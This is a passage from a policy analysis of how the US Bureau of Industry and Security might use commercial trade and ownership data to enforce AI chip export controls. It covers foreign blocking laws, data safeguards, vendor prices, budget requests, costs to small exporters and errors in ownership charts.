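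### Foreign laws that block disclosure

China's 2021 Data Security Law bars companies and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without Beijing's approval. A Chinese reseller that received a BIS subpoena would break Chinese law by answering it without that approval, and few would want to answer anyway. Other countries have narrower restrictions. Singapore's banking law, for example, protects customer information, although local police can usually get it for an investigation.

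American courts don't treat a foreign blocking law as a complete excuse. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records about a suspected North Korean front company. China had insisted that the United States request the records through a legal assistance treaty, but the court accepted that such requests had been unproductive in the past.

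That approach worked because the banks depended on access to the American financial system. A shell company in Kuala Lumpur with no American assets can ignore the subpoena and any fines that follow. BIS has more influence before the sale, while the buyer still wants the chips. It could make access to inventory and resale records a condition of the license, and a buyer that later cited a blocking law to withhold them would at least lose its supply of chips.

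Buying data avoids the subpoena problem, but blocking laws can also cut off the vendor's access to data. In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that researches companies, and detained five of its local employees. A vendor with staff in China has good reason to stop collecting records that Beijing considers sensitive. BIS should not assume that the Chinese procurement notices and registry entries it can buy today will still be available in five years.

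### Which safeguards would help

The ODNI framework requires intelligence agencies to control access to sensitive data, audit its use and set rules for keeping and deleting it. BIS could adopt similar rules without waiting for Congress, though their benefit would depend mostly on the details.

**Purpose limits** restrict what an agency may use data for. Limiting use to "export enforcement" is too broad to reassure anyone, but a ban on one particular use would be valuable. According to Kessler's (2026) testimony to a House committee, *FY27 BIS Budget*, BIS also runs the investigations that lead to tariffs under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, including those on semiconductors. A chip company that hands over its sales records to help catch smugglers may fear that BIS will use them to design a tariff on its products. BIS could promise not to use the records for tariff investigations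 without weakening enforcement.

Access logs record who searched for what. They can deter an employee from looking up an ex-husband or selling a customer list if someone reviews them. An agency that has trouble searching its own case files may not review its logs, so an inspector general or another outside office should check a sample.

**Deletion dates** have to balance privacy against the need for evidence. The ALX arrests came 33 months after the first alleged shipment, so a rule that deleted everything after a year would have removed the early records long before then. Sheppard Mullin reports that BIS's enforcement chief, David Peters, supports extending the time limit for bringing export cases from five years to ten, which would strengthen the argument for keeping data longer. A sensible compromise would be to keep company shipment records for as long as BIS can bring a case, and to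 delete personal details and cloud records within a year or so unless they relate to an open investigation.

Third-party auditors could read a company's full records and report only the anomalies to BIS. This protects customer lists better than any promise from BIS. But an auditor who doesn't know the site and visits only once may not notice a replica server. An auditor whom the seller chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient, so BIS should choose the auditor, even if the seller pays.

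### What the data costs

Federal contract records show that trade and ownership data is cheap for a government agency. BIS paid $161,438 in August 2025 for a year of the Global Trade Analytics Suite, a collection of trade data, according to IAPS's *BIS Supply Chain Intelligence Vendor Analysis*. That is less than 0.1 percent of its budget. BIS bought an earlier renewal for its Office of Technology Evaluation, which is on the licensing side, so investigators may not use this subscription much.

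BIS also has ownership data. In July 2022, Sayari announced a contract with the agency covering company ownership and customs records (Sayari, 2022). If BIS has kept renewing it, investigators had been using both kinds of data for almost four years when Banks wrote his letter. The announcement gives no price, but other agencies' purchases from Sayari suggest a range.

| Buyer | Date | What it bought | Price |
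|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | August 2025 | Trade data for one year | $161,438 |
| Homeland Security Investigations | September 2021 | Sayari license | $217,000 |
| Treasury Department | July 2022 | Sayari data as needed | Up to $8.5 million |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement | August 2022 | Four Sayari licenses for one year | Up to $89,000 |
| Department of Health and Human Services | December 2022 | Sayari data | $2.15 million |
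| Customs and Border Protection | September 2025 | Bundle of Sayari licenses for two years | Up to $10.8 million |

The prices come from federal contract notices reprinted in SAM Daily's *Sayari License* (2021) and SAM Daily (2022), from HigherGov's contract pages *70CMSD22P00000080* and *70B06C25C00000130*, and from Sayari itself for the Treasury deal. They aren't strictly comparable. The four licenses cost $22,250 each, while the customs agency's bundle costs about $5.4 million a year and presumably covers many users. Treasury's figure is a ceiling, and its actual spending may have been lower.

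Teardown laboratories don't publish comparable prices. BIS would probably have to negotiate a fee for each chip, and a rush job on a hard-to-get processor could cost far more than a standard report.

The systems and staff needed to use the data cost much more than the data. BIS told Senate staff in 2024 that modernizing its systems and hiring the necessary technical staff would cost about $25 million a year for four years. That annual cost is about 155 times the price of the trade-data contract.

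### What BIS has asked for, and what it has

BIS's budget for fiscal 2026 is $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee. The agency had asked for $303 million, saying that each enforcement officer was handling an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*).

For fiscal 2027 BIS has asked for $450 million, an increase of $215 million. Kessler's testimony accounts for nearly all of it:

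- $179 million would raise the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. The overseas part of the unit would grow from 25 officials to 65.
- $20 million would go to Section 232 investigations.
- $11.7 million would pay for 38 positions, mostly engineers and other technical experts who support enforcement.

These add up to $210.7 million, which leaves about $4 million of the increase for everything else. Even if BIS spent all of that on modernizing its systems, it would cover only about a sixth of the annual cost BIS estimated in 2024. Some of the enforcement money may pay for software and data, since it comes to about $484,000 per added position, which is high even after allowing for equipment and overseas postings. BIS could also pay for software out of its existing budget. But Kessler doesn't mention a new data system, and he blames the agency's problems on a shortage of staff.

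BIS's FY 2027 request includes people who could use the commercial data. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists 57 positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases, compared with 290 for agents.

Congress seems willing to pay for most of this. The House Appropriations Committee approved the full $450 million. A Senate Appropriations Committee draft dated November 12, 2026, would provide $414 million and sets nothing aside for data or software (*Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice*, 2026). When that draft appeared, the government was running on a stopgap law that President Trump had signed on September 2 (Williams, *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*, 2026). The law keeps agencies open through December 11 (Roll Call, *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat*, 2026).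 Stopgaps normally hold agencies close to the previous year's spending, so BIS can't yet count on the new positions.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). Sheppard Mullin quotes him as saying that agents bring in three to ten times their cost each year. Kessler puts BIS's penalties at $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and says that BIS has since settled with the toolmaker Applied Materials for $252 million. But a few large settlements are weak evidence of how much each additional agent would bring in. The money also normally goes to the Treasury rather than to BIS.

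Fines are a poor measure of success against chip smuggling in particular, because large American companies pay them and a shell company in Malaysia usually pays nothing. An agency that has to justify its budget by its fines would have a reason to pursue another large company like Applied Materials instead of a reseller in Penang.

### Agents, checks or data

To compare data with end-use checks, BIS would need to know what a check costs. Its traveling teams offer a rough estimate, since two agents complete 25 to 30 checks in a week. At $484,000 per position, an agent costs about $9,300 a week. If each week abroad requires another three weeks of preparation and paperwork, the two agents cost about $74,000 for the four weeks. Adding $20,000 for travel brings the total to $94,000, or roughly $3,500 per check.

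| Purchase | Approximate price | What $25 million would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement position for a year | $484,000 | 52 |
| BIS's trade-data contract for a year | $161,000 | 155 |
| Ownership-data license for a year | $22,250 | 1,120 |
| End-use check by a traveling team | $3,500 | 7,100 |

BIS would not need 155 subscriptions to the same trade database, and 7,100 checks would be almost four times as many as it completed in fiscal 2025. But the prices show that paying for data takes little money away from hiring agents. If BIS gave up its trade-data contract, the savings would cover a third of the cost of one agent or pay for about 46 more checks.

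Most of the cost comes from following up on the data. Visiting all 575 buyers flagged in the earlier invented example, most of them falsely, would cost about $2 million, 12 times the price of the trade data. A better screen that halved the number of visits would save $1 million a year, so spending a modest share of the $25 million for software on one looks like a good investment. A third or fourth data subscription probably wouldn't be worth the money.

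The comparison also depends on what BIS does next. Unlike a database, an agent can arrest someone, but an agent with 26 cases and 19 leads may spend most of the week on the wrong ones. If BIS gets the 370 new enforcement positions, better data will become more valuable because there will be enough people to act on it.

### Small exporters

Companies bear much of the cost of export controls, and the burden is heaviest for small ones. Suppose a reseller sells four AI servers a year for $260,000 each and keeps 5 percent, or $52,000. One ownership-data license at the 2022 government price would take 43 percent of that. The same license would take about 0.04 percent of the earnings of a distributor that sold 4,000 servers at the same price and margin.

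The reseller can check the government's lists of restricted parties for free, but those lists don't show that a customer in Penang has a Chinese parent. BIS's rule on affiliates of listed companies would make ownership checks necessary for many more sales. Sheppard Mullin wrote in June 2026 that a pause in the rule would end on November 9, and advised companies to examine their distributors and customers before then.

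Small firms also depend more on free official advice because they can afford little paid advice. BIS seems to be offering less of it. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* finds that government training and outreach have slowed while fines have risen, and that pending legislation could raise fines further. In *Mind the Gap*, Powers (2026) likewise says the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry. According to Sheppard Mullin, nothing in the 2027 request would improve guidance or clear the backlog of license applications.

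The cost of checking buyers is a problem for tracing as well as for fairness. Many of the shell companies that divert chips buy from small resellers, so BIS benefits if those resellers can recognize a suspicious buyer. It could run a free service that checks a buyer's registration number against ownership records and returns a warning without revealing the underlying data. Vendors might object because they sell that service, and BIS would have to pay for wider rights to the data. Some small resellers would ignore the warnings, but they could no longer cite cost as a reason not to check.

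### Errors that nobody can check

A vendor's ownership chart may combine a registry entry, a translated name and a software-generated guess, but the customer often sees only the finished chart. If each link in a chart is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a chart with four links has about a 19 percent chance of containing a mistake (1 − 0.95⁴).

When several agencies buy from the same vendor, its mistakes can look like confirmed facts. Customs and Border Protection, the Treasury and BIS have all been Sayari customers. If Sayari's software wrongly connected a Malaysian company to a listed Chinese one, analysts at all three might find the same link and treat their agreement as confirmation.

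The ODNI framework tells intelligence agencies to make a reasonable effort to identify the original source of purchased data and to assess its quality. It also warns them to consider whether a vendor can see and reuse their search terms. This matters for BIS because a list of the companies its agents have looked up would be very useful to a smuggler.

BIS can test a vendor's accuracy without seeing its code. It has years of closed cases in which investigators established who owned what, and it could ask vendors to trace those companies without telling them the answers. To measure false alarms, it could use buyers that passed an end-use check. About three-quarters of checks come back favorable, which would have provided nearly 1,400 such buyers in fiscal 2025. Some of them may have fooled the inspectors, so the test wouldn't be perfect, but a vendor that flagged hundreds of them would need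 to explain why.

BIS should also require the original document behind any link before acting on it. An analyst can use an unexplained match to decide whom to investigate, but a company that loses its suppliers because it was put on the Entity List should be able to find out whether the reason was a registry filing or a misspelled name.
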